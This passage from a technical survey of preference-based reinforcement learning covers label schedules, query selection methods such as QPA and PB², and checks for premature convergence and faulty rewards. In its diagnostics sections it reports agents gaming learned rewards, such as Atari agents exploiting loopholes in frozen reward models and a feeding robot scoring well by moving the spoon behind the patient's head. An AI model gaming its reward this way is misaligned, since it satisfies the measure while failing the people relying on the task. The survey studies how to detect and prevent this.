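| With both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On the walking task, the warm start adds 72 and 52 points by itself, which is less than the spread between runs, and 221 and 284 points when added to the filter. It matters less on the button task, where most of the improvement at 30% comes from the filter. The walking agents had only 500 or 1,000 labels, while the button agents had 10,000 or 20,000, and the researchers concluded that the warm start is crucial when labels are scarce. These results don't show whether the gains came from changing the reward model or preserving the critic, because the warm start does both.

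Averaged over five error rates, RIME did better than PEBBLE on five of six tasks and about the same on the sixth. In another test, five students with no background in robotics tried to teach Hopper to do backflips with 100 labels. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but the RIME agent still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

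### Rewards learned elsewhere

A designer can also start from a reward learned from demonstrations or from other tasks. This needs no labels on the new task, but it does require the earlier data, and the new labels must still be able to change the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that stopped changing when the researchers switched from a squared-error loss on demonstrations to the cross-entropy loss for preferences, because the gradient fell almost to zero. They had more success keeping the first reward fixed and learning a correction to it. RIME makes the same change of loss and still improves on PEBBLE, so a pre-trained reward doesn't always get stuck this way.

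*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences from related tasks. In the main robot-arm experiments, they pre-trained a reward model on three tasks with 100 labels each and transferred it to a new task. The program labelled pairs of clips from the new task without human input, by copying the labels of similar pairs from the old tasks. An earlier transfer method, designed for about 10,000 labels over ten tasks, did poorly with the same 300 labels, even with 100 extra labels on the new task.

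Wang and colleagues measured the value of the starting reward by replacing the pre-trained reward model with a random one and keeping the copied labels. Early learning slowed, but on several tasks the agent recovered later. On those tasks, a poor first reward therefore didn't hold the agent back permanently, at least on average over five runs. However, the agent could use copied labels to recover, and these required no human effort. An agent that learns from people would have to use part of its label budget to recover.

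## Choosing when to ask for labels and which behaviour to show

The timing of queries and the choice of segments affect how many labels an agent needs to correct a poor first reward. Early queries can catch an error before the policy acts on it, but an agent that has learned little cannot show the labeller much. Later queries cover more skilled behaviour, but the policy may already have converged.

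### Asking most queries early

Christiano and colleagues let the rate of labelling fall during training, a schedule they called label annealing. They wanted a good reward model from the start but also needed labels for the new states that the agent would reach later. On Atari, after the first 500 labels, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far, in millions. The rate halves by frame 5 million and falls to a tenth by frame 45 million. Adding it up from the start to frame $T$ gives $5\ln(1+T/5)$, so the share of labels that arrive in the first 5 million of 50 million frames is

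$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 11} = \frac{0.693}{2.398} \approx 29\%$$

With 5,000 labels still to collect, that is about 1,445 in the first tenth of training and 200 in the last. But the program lowered the rate in steps, once every 5 million frames. If each step took its rate from the formula at its first frame, 34% of the labels would come in the first tenth of training. The robotics tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million.

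Human labellers followed the schedule only approximately. One contractor departed from it during the Hopper run, and Christiano and colleagues blamed this for the agent's irregular progress. They also suspected that uneven labelling on Atari had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space.

### Asking most queries late

Bewley and Lecue instead increase the size of the label batches over time. Their queries compare trajectories, each the record of one episode, and can use any trajectory the agent has produced so far. If the labelling rate were constant, the earliest trajectories would receive most of the labels because they would be available for longest.

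To see how strong this bias is, let $k$ be the total number of labels and $N$ the final number of trajectories. A constant rate means $k/N$ labels each time the agent adds a trajectory. When the pool holds $n$ trajectories, it contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, which share those labels equally. A pair whose newer member is trajectory $m$ joins the pool when $n=m$, so over the whole run it can expect

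$$\frac{k}{N}\sum_{n=m}^{N}\frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k}{N}\left(\frac{1}{m-1}-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

labels. The sum simplifies because each term equals $\frac{1}{n-1}-\frac{1}{n}$, so neighbouring terms cancel. With 200 trajectories, the pair made up of the first two expects 199 times as many labels as a pair whose newer member is trajectory 101. With 600 labels, the first trajectory would appear in about 29 queries and the last in 0.03.

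Bewley and Lecue correct this in two ways. They collect a batch after every $f$ new trajectories, and every pair in the batch must include at least one of those $f$. Each pair therefore qualifies for exactly one batch. The number that qualify for batch $b$ is the number of pairs in the pool now minus the number at the previous batch:

$$fb(fb-1) - f(b-1)\big(f(b-1)-1\big) = f^2(2b-1)-f$$

They also give each batch labels in proportion to this number. Since all $N(N-1)$ pairs share $k$ labels, the size of batch $b$ is

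$$k_b = k\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{N(N-1)}$$

rounded to a whole number. For 600 labels, 200 trajectories and a batch every 10 trajectories, $N(N-1)$ is 39,800. The first batch has 90 qualifying pairs and gets $600 \times 90/39{,}800 = 1.36$ labels, which rounds to 1. The last has 3,890 and gets 58.6, which rounds to 59. Each batch in between has about three more labels than the one before.

Under this schedule, each trajectory appears in six queries on average. Most of the improvement comes from the rule about new trajectories, not from the growing batches. If the program kept that rule but made 30 queries in every batch, a trajectory from the first batch would appear in about 15 queries and one from the last in about 3.

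### What the schedules assume

The table compares the two schedules against a constant rate. The annealing figures leave out the initial 500 labels, and the figures for growing batches cover the 200 trajectories collected before the reward is frozen.

| Schedule | Labels in first 10% | Labels in first half | Labels in last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing (Atari) | 29% | 75% | 4% |
| Constant rate | 10% | 50% | 10% |
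| Growing batches | 1% | 24% | 19% |

Annealing makes sense if early errors do the most harm and the policy needs fewer corrections later. But an agent that first reaches a new part of a game near the end of training will have few labels left for that part.

Using growing batches means assuming that every pair of trajectories should have the same chance of a label, and that an agent can safely train for a while on almost no information. Bewley and Lecue's reward starts at zero everywhere, and the first five batches contain 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 labels, so a quarter of the way through, the reward depends on 35 labels. As with the running robot, this does little harm unless the policy narrows before most of the labels arrive. The designer must also know the final number of trajectories in advance.

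The schedules differ partly because they suit different pools of queries. The bias towards early trajectories arises when a program draws queries from the agent's whole history. If it draws them only from recent behaviour, a constant query rate spreads the labels evenly over training.

In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising schedules for PEBBLE with the same total number of labels. The falling schedule began with batches twice the constant size, and the rising one with batches half the constant size. Neither brought a large gain on most tasks, and the researchers judged both less effective than the constant schedule. These tests used a labeller that made no mistakes, and the agents had explored before the first query, so a bad early reward was less of a danger. The change in the first batch was also only twofold, whereas growing batches would reduce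 the first batch in the calculation above from 30 labels to 1.

Even with a constant batch size, most labels can come early in training, because many experiments stop labelling long before it ends. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* used batches of 10 queries every 20,000 steps on its two-legged walking task, so a budget of 100 labels ran out after about 200,000 steps. On some harder tasks, its agents at first learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, but their progress stalled after the labels stopped.

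### Querying where reward models disagree

When a program asks for labels, it also has to choose which segments to show. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling. Their program drew ten candidate pairs of segments for each query it would make, and each of the three reward models in an ensemble predicted the probability that the labeller would prefer the first segment. The program then asked about the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the models.

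For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107, while predictions of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45 have a variance of 0.002. Three predictions of 0.5 have zero variance, even though the answer is as uncertain as it could be. Entropy sampling, a related method, would choose a pair with these last predictions, because it uses a single model and selects pairs with predictions near 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on the four-legged walking task, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs for each method. Agents earned higher returns with either method than with pairs chosen at random, even though more of the queries ended in ties. Coverage sampling, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did no better than random choice and took longer to run. These results come from one task, and Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement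 sampling sometimes did worse than random choice.

Disagreement sampling could help in the running robot example, where the only label that covers running is misleading. Christiano and colleagues train each model on a random resample of the labels, which omits any particular label about 37% of the time. With three models, there is a 70% chance that at least one trains on the misleading label and at least one does not, so their predictions about running may well differ. If the models differ only in their random starting parameters, they all train on the misleading label and lack this source of disagreement.

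However, the program can only choose from behaviour that the agent has recorded. At temperature 0.2, the robot runs in 0.0045% of its segments. To ask 100 queries, the program would draw 1,000 candidate pairs from recent behaviour, and the chance that any of them shows running is about 9%. That is higher than the 0.9% for 100 random queries but still low, and the program would also have to select the pair that shows running.

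Disagreement sampling also takes no account of whether the uncertain behaviour might be good. Bewley and Lecue instead give each trajectory an optimistic score,

$$u = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is its estimated total reward, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in that estimate and $\lambda$ sets the degree of optimism. The program favours pairs with high combined scores. With $\lambda = 1$, a trajectory with an estimate of 2 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 5, ahead of one with an estimate of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. One reason they give for this choice is to stop agents from stagnating at a mediocre level. If labels mostly compare bad behaviour with worse, the reward model has little basis for telling good behaviour from very good.

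After the first query, they also require every pair to include a trajectory that already has a label. This links all the labelled trajectories through comparisons, so the program can place them on a common scale. It doesn't guarantee that very different kinds of behaviour will be compared directly.

### Querying what the agent does now

Uncertain segments may be irrelevant to the agent's current problem. *Query-Policy Misalignment* gives the example of a robot trying to grasp blocks while its labeller answers queries about something else. The labels may improve the reward model overall without helping the robot grasp them.

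The researchers measured how likely the current policy was to produce the segments that PEBBLE chose for its queries. On three walking and running tasks, the likelihood was low. Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes:

- It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10. PEBBLE's store of candidates in these tests held 100.
- Half of the experience used to train the critic comes from those same recent trajectories, and the other half from the whole replay buffer.
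- It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

The argument for this is that an agent improves its current policy in small steps, so its reward model and critic need to be accurate for behaviour close to that policy. The researchers support this with an error bound like the one in RIME, with an added term for errors in training the critic. Like RIME's bound, it doesn't cover behaviour that the policy avoids.

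The researchers compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions. An error-free script gave the labels. The table shows true reward per episode, or the success rate for the door task, averaged over five runs.

| Task and number of labels | Trained on true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 60 | 949 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
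| Two-legged walking, 150 | 949 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Humanoid standing, 5,000 | 503 | 28 | 45 | 79 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on all 15 reported combinations of task and budget. Some differences are uncertain. On four-legged walking, for example, QPA beat PEBBLE by 179 points, but both methods had a standard deviation of about 300. No method did well on the humanoid task with 5,000 labels. QPA also beat PEBBLE on cheetah running with 100 labels from two people.

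Recent queries account for part of the improvement. Adding them to PEBBLE, with no other change, clearly raised performance on the three tasks where the researchers had measured the mismatch. From a wider set of tests, however, they concluded that the method also needed the change to the critic's training data.

They then tested QPA with 20% or 50% of the queries drawn from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. They attribute this to random queries from old experience including good behaviour only by luck. However, if the store of recent trajectories is very small, the two segments in a query tend to be similar, so the label provides less information.

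### Giving the labeller more varied behaviour

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that QPA can trap an agent. For example, the running robot would probably stay stuck because QPA would show the labeller one shuffle after another.

Their method, PB², trains three agents at once on a shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving in a way that sets them apart:

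$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

Here $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to agent $i$ after seeing the state $s$. If the discriminator assigns equal probability to all three agents, the logarithm is −1.10. If it assigns 90% to the right agent, the logarithm is −0.11. An agent gets the bonus only while its learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, which keeps it from learning behaviour that is different but useless.

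After each batch of labels, the program copies the anchor's policy and critic to the other two agents and switches off the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps, so that all three can adjust to the new reward. Queries come from recent trajectories, as in QPA, but can compare one agent's behaviour with another's.

Driss and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. After the same four labels, QPA and PB² both learned a reward that favoured the upper left, which had no route to the goal. After 20 labels, the QPA agent was still there. In the PB² run, one of the three agents had found a better route by the twelfth label. Comparisons between that route and the other two agents' behaviour then corrected the shared reward, and by the sixteenth label all three agents were following that route.

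This single pair of runs shows premature convergence and recovery, but the averages over five runs are less clear. The table includes a control in which several agents each train on their own reward model from an ensemble, with no bonus for differing from each other. Scores closer to zero are better in the open arena, and higher scores are better in the maze.

| Task and number of labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | Separate reward models |
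|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −321 |
| Open arena, 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −168 |
| Open arena, 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −214 |
| Open arena, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −116 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Maze, 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 73 |
| Maze, 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 118 |
| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 107 |

PB² led in the arena until the tenth label, when QPA overtook it. In the maze, PB² moved from last place to first by the end. The spread between runs was often as large as the differences between methods. The arena results conflict with the QPA researchers' test on almost the same task with a budget of eight labels, where recent queries led to faster learning than random or disagreement queries. The QPA researchers used segments of 5 steps, while Driss and colleagues used segments of 20 to 50, but neither set of experiments shows whether this explains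 the conflict.

On four walking and running tasks, with ten runs each, PB² and QPA performed about equally when the labeller made no mistakes. Driss and colleagues then made the labeller answer at random whenever the two segments had similar true returns. With a 10% threshold for similarity, PB² scored about 750 on two-legged walking, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The control with separate reward models did about as well as QPA, which suggests that an ensemble adds little variety by itself. These results support a different benefit from the one in the maze: agents that behave differently produce pairs that are easier to judge, so fewer labels are wrong.

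PB² might still miss running, the better behaviour in the robot example. Shuffling has a learned reward of 1 and running −1, so an agent that ran in more than 5% of its segments would fall below 90% of the anchor's reward and lose its bonus. If the two extra agents each ran in 5% of their segments, a batch of 100 random queries would show running about seven times. However, they could earn the same bonus without running, by shuffling in a distinctive way.

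Other researchers have a single agent try a wider range of behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the stored labels cover too little behaviour, so a reward model trained on them is reliable only for familiar trajectories. Its errors are most harmful on behaviour just outside what the current policy does, because they misdirect the policy's next updates.

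Proximal policy exploration sends the agent into rarely sampled regions close to its current policy, then selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for labelling. On continuous-control tasks, it made better use of labels and experience than the methods it was compared with. This supports wider coverage, but only near the current policy, so the method would help most when the better behaviour is close to what the agent already does.

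### Whether the two approaches conflict

QPA and PB² agree more than their arguments suggest. PB² keeps QPA's rule of asking about recent behaviour, but changes the behaviour itself. The QPA researchers object to exploration in the choice of queries, but not to exploration by the policy. QPA did worse when they removed the reward for randomness from their agent's learning algorithm. An earlier version of proximal policy exploration, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024), likewise combined policy-aligned queries with deliberate variety in the feedback, and reported gains from both.

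They do conflict over old experience. Suppose a tenth of the running robot's stored segments date from when it was choosing at temperature 1, and the rest from temperature 0.2. A batch of 100 queries drawn at random from the whole store would then have an 84% chance of showing running at least once, compared with 0.9% if all were drawn from recent behaviour. If only 20 of the 100 were drawn from the whole store, the chance would still be about 30%. The early behaviour is valuable here because the current policy no longer produces it, which is also why QPA discards it.

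The QPA result that querying old behaviour lowers performance is an average over runs, so it would not show whether a few trapped agents gain a lot while most agents lose a little. Old experience also doesn't help an agent that has never tried the better behaviour. Such an agent has to be made to act differently, as PB² and proximal policy exploration attempt to do.

One way to combine the approaches is to explore widely at first and concentrate on the current policy later. *SENIOR* (2025) does this with an exploration bonus whose weight shrinks exponentially during training. The bonus is highest for states that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent experience. It would not help the running robot, because running has appeared in only one query and would earn only a small bonus. If the robot settled late in training, the bonus would also have mostly faded.

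The results from Driss and colleagues give mixed support for this order. In the arena, QPA did worst of the four methods in the table with few labels and best with ten, which is consistent with variety mattering most at the start. In the maze, PB² gained an advantage over QPA only after 12 labels, and the advantage was largest at 20. So a varied population helped most there after the single agent had settled in the wrong place. The right time to look beyond the current policy seems to depend on whether the agent is stuck, which can't be determined from the number of labels used so far.

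## Telling whether a run has converged too early

Researchers working in simulation can plot the true reward and see that a run has stalled. Someone training a real robot has only the learned reward, the labels and the networks' outputs, and from these a stuck agent can look much like one that has finished learning. In the running robot example, the predicted return (the total predicted reward per episode) is steady, each shuffle looks as good as the last, and the reward model ranks shuffles well.

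A poor result also has several possible causes, and no single check detects all of them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, list four: the reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, labellers may make mistakes, or labellers may want something different from what the benchmark rewards. In premature convergence, another cause is that too few labels cover the better behaviour.

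### Predicted return and fresh comparisons

A rising predicted return means that the policy is getting better at whatever the reward model rewards. To check whether the behaviour is also improving, the program can save copies of the policy during training and have the labeller compare segments from those copies with segments from the current policy. If the predicted return has risen but the labeller prefers the current policy in only half the comparisons, the policy may be exploiting an error in the reward model.

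The same reward model has to score both policies. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output every 100,000 steps, so a plot of predicted return over a whole run could rise or fall just because the scale changed.

Small samples are another problem. With 20 comparisons, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so a policy that wins 12 of them may be better than the old one, equal to it or worse. With 100 comparisons, the margin is about 10 points, but some of the experiments described above had only 100 labels in total. The program can still add the labels from these comparisons to the training data afterwards.

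The labellers' habits can also hide a problem. In Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. The same people might judge this to be progress when making fresh comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues also found that labellers favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. A clip of under two seconds can look promising even if the agent has been doing the same thing for an hour, so it helps to show labellers some whole episodes.

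This check is better at finding reward hacking than premature convergence, because in premature convergence the predicted return usually levels off along with the true score. A brief gap between the two is not conclusive either. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted return rose, even when labels were still arriving, and especially when the labels were noisy.

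### Accuracy on old and new labels

The program can test the reward model on each new batch of labels before training on it. It can then compare the model's accuracy on the new batch with its accuracy on the labels it trained on and on older labels held out of training. Accuracy that is high on the training labels but low on the held-out ones indicates overfitting. If accuracy is high on both but low on the new batch, the agent has probably moved on to behaviour that the old labels don't cover.

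Holding out labels leaves fewer for training. Ibarz and colleagues held out roughly 2,500 of their 6,800 labels, or about 37%. They strengthened the penalty on large network weights whenever the average loss on the held-out labels was more than 50% above the training loss.

Accuracy on new labels can fall even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose the true rewards of two segments differ by 2. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better one 88% of the time, so a perfect model matches the label 88% of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, its accuracy falls to 55%. Driss and colleagues observe that policies trained on the current reward model tend to produce similar queries, which makes such small differences more common. Asking the labeller some queries twice helps to show what accuracy is possible. Two independent answers would agree 79% of the time when the difference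 is 2, and about half the time when it is 0.2.

Tien and colleagues found that high accuracy can also be misleading. Besides the reaching task described earlier, they tested a robot that feeds a patient and one that scratches an itch. The table compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the true reward.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out labels | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
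| Success rate, trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Predicted return, trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding. Held-out labels from the same data were unlikely to reveal this error, because they also covered few approaches from other directions.

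An agent can also play well when its reward model has a high loss. In the driving game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had a loss more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent played better than the human demonstrator. The model could not rank nearly identical clips that differed by a single point, but it had learned to penalize crashes.

### Ensemble disagreement and state coverage

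If the reward models in an ensemble disagree about the agent's current behaviour, the labels are not enough to determine how good that behaviour is. To detect premature convergence, it is more useful to measure disagreement about behaviour the agent has abandoned, for example on old segments from the replay buffer. If the models agreed about the agent's current shuffling but disagreed about running, which it had abandoned, that would suggest the labels lack information about running.

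Agreement between models is harder to interpret. If three models are each trained on their own random resample, there is about a 25% chance that all three resamples include the misleading label that ranks running below shuffling. All three models may then give running a low reward.

Narrowing state coverage is a sign that new queries are about to become less informative. The program can track coverage with the distances between neighbouring states that PEBBLE uses for exploration, or with the entropy of the policy's choices. Raising $e$ to the power of this entropy gives an effective number of behaviours. For the running robot, this number is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 0.2, when the robot shuffles nearly all the time. If the learned rewards were correct, the robot would run nearly all the time at temperature 0.2, and the number would be 1.0005, which is even lower than for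 the stuck policy. A narrow policy therefore indicates premature convergence only if it narrowed before the labeller had compared the alternatives.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a related measure, which is how likely the current policy is to produce the queried segments. A low likelihood means the labels concern behaviour the agent no longer produces. A high likelihood does not guarantee a good policy, since a robot stuck shuffling would score very well if every query showed its own shuffling.

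### Critic estimates and observed returns

A critic that overestimates future reward can hold the policy to a poor choice. To test for this, the program runs the current policy, adds up the discounted learned rewards that actually follow, and subtracts the total from the critic's estimate:

$$\text{bias} = Q(s_0,a_0) - \sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

If the critic's estimate is 60 and the observed total is 45, the estimate is a third too high. With soft actor-critic, the total must also include the algorithm's bonus for randomness. A gap just after a refit is normal, because the critic needs time to adjust to the new rewards.

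This check does not require the true reward, and it separates the critic's errors from the reward model's. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound with a term for each type of error, and the bias above concerns only the critic's term.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compared critics' estimates with returns under the true reward, on cheetah running. The critic overestimated these returns by 32% in SURF, 25% in a method called MRN and 7% in the paper's own method, also called STAR. These figures combine errors in the critic with errors in the reward model.

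*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applied the check to five tasks on real robots, using episodes that succeeded after a person had stepped in. For stretches of poor behaviour, an existing method's critic overestimated the return on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114, while the new method's critic underestimated it on all five, by 0.042 to 0.152. The person's help contributed to the observed returns, which may therefore be higher than the policy could have achieved alone, so even a critic that matched them could be too optimistic.

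Critic outputs can also guide resets, as in *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*. But an accurate critic shows only that the agent has correctly estimated its own behaviour's return under the learned reward, and the stuck robot's critic could estimate the return from shuffling exactly.

### The retraining test

The retraining test checks the reward model more directly. The researcher freezes the reward model, trains a new, randomly initialised agent on it, and sees whether that agent learns the intended behaviour. In simulation, the researcher can score the new agent with the true reward, but elsewhere a labeller has to compare it with the original agent. The test needs few labels but at least one complete training run, and preferably several, because results vary between runs.

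McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested rewards learned in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. A script supplied 2,000 labels over 50 rounds, and the researchers varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, so the agent trained for about 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

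More training between label collections raised the original agents' true return but lowered the retrained agents' true return. To someone comparing only the original agents, 8 million steps would have seemed the better choice.

McKinney and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the mix of labelled segments. In an example run with 8 million steps, most segments had a high true reward, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread across good and bad behaviour. If an agent needs 400,000 steps to learn to run well, for example, and each round collects 40 labels, then collecting every 20,000 steps would give about 800 labels during that period, but collecting every 160,000 steps would give only about 100. A reward model with so few labels on clumsy behaviour may train a new agent poorly. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers changed the mix of segments only indirectly, through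 the amount of training. They also found no such effect in a small grid world.

In a larger grid world, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so few labels covered the other room. With a single reward network, some retrained agents did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. The network had sometimes assigned high rewards to unfamiliar states by accident. Averaging five networks reduced these accidental rewards, and every retrained agent then did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

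In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran a retraining test on nine Atari games. They took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, but they did not do significantly better on any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The new agents found loopholes in the reward on these games, and their predicted return rose sharply while their score fell. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. While labels are still arriving, a labeller can mark down a loophole once the agent starts using it often.

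More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that retrained agents were near-optimal on traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose control. The rewards may have been more robust because they began as hand-written functions. Retraining for longer than during reward learning tests the reward more severely than the original run did. It improved the pandemic results, but substantially longer retraining made the glucose results worse, so the paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as during reward learning.

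### Why a good agent can have a poor reward

Several different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which the true reward for reaching a goal block was 1, while the learned reward for reaching it was close to 0 but still encouraged the right behaviour. In another example, a learned reward would have failed completely in a new environment because it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

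The original agent also trains on a series of reward models, each of which only has to be accurate about behaviour the agent can reach at the time. Suppose early labels teach a robot to stand and later ones compare only styles of running. The reward model may become less accurate about standing, which does no harm to a robot that already stands. But a new agent starts on the floor and has only the last reward model, so this inaccuracy could keep it from learning to stand.

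A reward that is inaccurate overall can still be helpful. In a navigation task, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a reward learned from recent behaviour differed from the true reward but discouraged detours more strictly, which made it a better guide for the current policy. Because the method is designed to make the reward accurate near the current policy, its rewards might well fail a retraining test.

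Passing the retraining test doesn't show that the original agent is good, either. Agents retrained on the running robot's reward would learn to shuffle, and a labeller would find them just as good as the original.

A failed test matters to anyone planning to reset the policy, because the new policy has to relearn the task from the current reward. McKinney and colleagues accept that it may not matter to someone who needs only a passable policy for the training environment.

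### From a symptom to a cause

The checks can be run in sequence, for example when the labeller has seen no improvement for several label batches or the agent is visibly doing the task badly.

1. Find behaviour that differs from the agent's current behaviour, in old experience, other runs, demonstrations or a more random version of the policy. Ask the labeller to compare it with what the agent does now. If the current behaviour wins, the agent may have finished learning, or nobody may have recorded anything better. Only wider exploration can settle which.
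2. If the labeller prefers the other behaviour, score both with the reward model, using whole episodes where possible. If the current behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong, so go to step 3. If the better behaviour scores higher, the agent is failing to maximise the reward, so go to step 5.
3. Count the earlier labels that cover the better behaviour. If there are few or none, the cause is missing data, and the remedy is to collect more labels on that behaviour and refit.
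4. If there are plenty, train a new reward model from scratch on the same labels, apart from a held-out set. If it ranks the held-out pairs correctly and the old model does not, the old model has probably overfitted. If both fit their training labels but fail on held-out ones, both have overfitted. If neither fits even its training labels, look for inconsistent labels or for information missing from the model's inputs.
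5. Freeze the reward and compare the critic's estimates with observed returns. Then test whether the critic or the policy can still learn.

For the running robot, step 1 might use five queries pairing old segments of running with shuffling. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula has about a 99% chance of choosing running in most of them. The reward model scores running at −1 and shuffling at 1, and only one earlier label covers running, so the cause is missing data.

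Tien and colleagues used a version of step 2. On all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward had a higher predicted return than the agent trained on the true reward (see the table above). Training had therefore raised the learned reward as intended, but that reward was wrong.

For step 5, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) offers a test of whether a network has lost its ability to learn. The researcher copies a stalled agent, freezes the final part of its network and adds two new parts with identical random parameters. The output becomes

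$$h_{\theta}(z) + h_{\theta'_1}(z) - h_{\theta'_2}(z)$$

where $z$ is the output of the earlier layers, $h_\theta$ is the frozen part, and only $\theta'_1$ trains. The new parts cancel out at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but it now has fresh parameters to learn with. If the copy then improves faster than the original, the old network was holding it back. On the Atari game Phoenix, the copy escaped a plateau, while on Robotank there was no sign of a problem.

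*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the same change to the policy and the critic separately, on running tasks learned from images, and concluded that the critic was the main source of the problem. Both studies used correct rewards. If the reward is learned, freezing it during the test prevents new labels from causing the improvement. Another option is to relabel the old agent's stored data with the frozen reward model and train a new agent on it, as in the buffer-transfer experiment.

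If fresh parameters make no difference, the agent may not be exploring enough to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes an estimate of sub-optimality to help distinguish exploration problems from optimization problems in ordinary reinforcement learning.

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and a run can have more than one fault. STAR, for example, limits overconfidence in the reward model and restrains the policy to reduce overestimation by the critic. On cheetah running, Bai and colleagues report a score of 714 with both measures, 609 without the reward-model measure, 580 without the policy measure and 492 with neither. An agent that stays stuck after one repair may therefore need another pass through the sequence from step 1.

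## Refitting the reward as new labels arrive

When too few labels cover the better behaviour, the program has to collect more of them and refit the reward model. The result depends on which old labels it keeps and which weights the fitting starts from.

Suppose the labeller compares running with shuffling five more times and picks running every time. If the program fits these five labels together with the old one that favours shuffling, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of log 5 ≈ 1.6 in favour of running, close to the true gap of 2. If it fits only the five new labels, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes five identical choices more probable. The new labels also contain no information about lying still.

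| Method | Starting point | Labels used | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Old parameters | All | Early mistakes persist in the parameters |
| Retrain | Fresh parameters | All | The reward jumps between refits |
| Label window | Usually old parameters | Recent only | The model forgets behaviour the agent has abandoned |
| Added correction | A fixed earlier reward | All | The correction is too small for the error |

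With any of these methods, an agent that uses a replay buffer also has to relabel it.

In the robot example, continuing to train the existing reward and retraining from scratch would give the same reward gaps, because only one set of gaps minimizes the loss. A neural network or a decision tree, however, can reach different rewards from different starting points.

### How many old labels to keep

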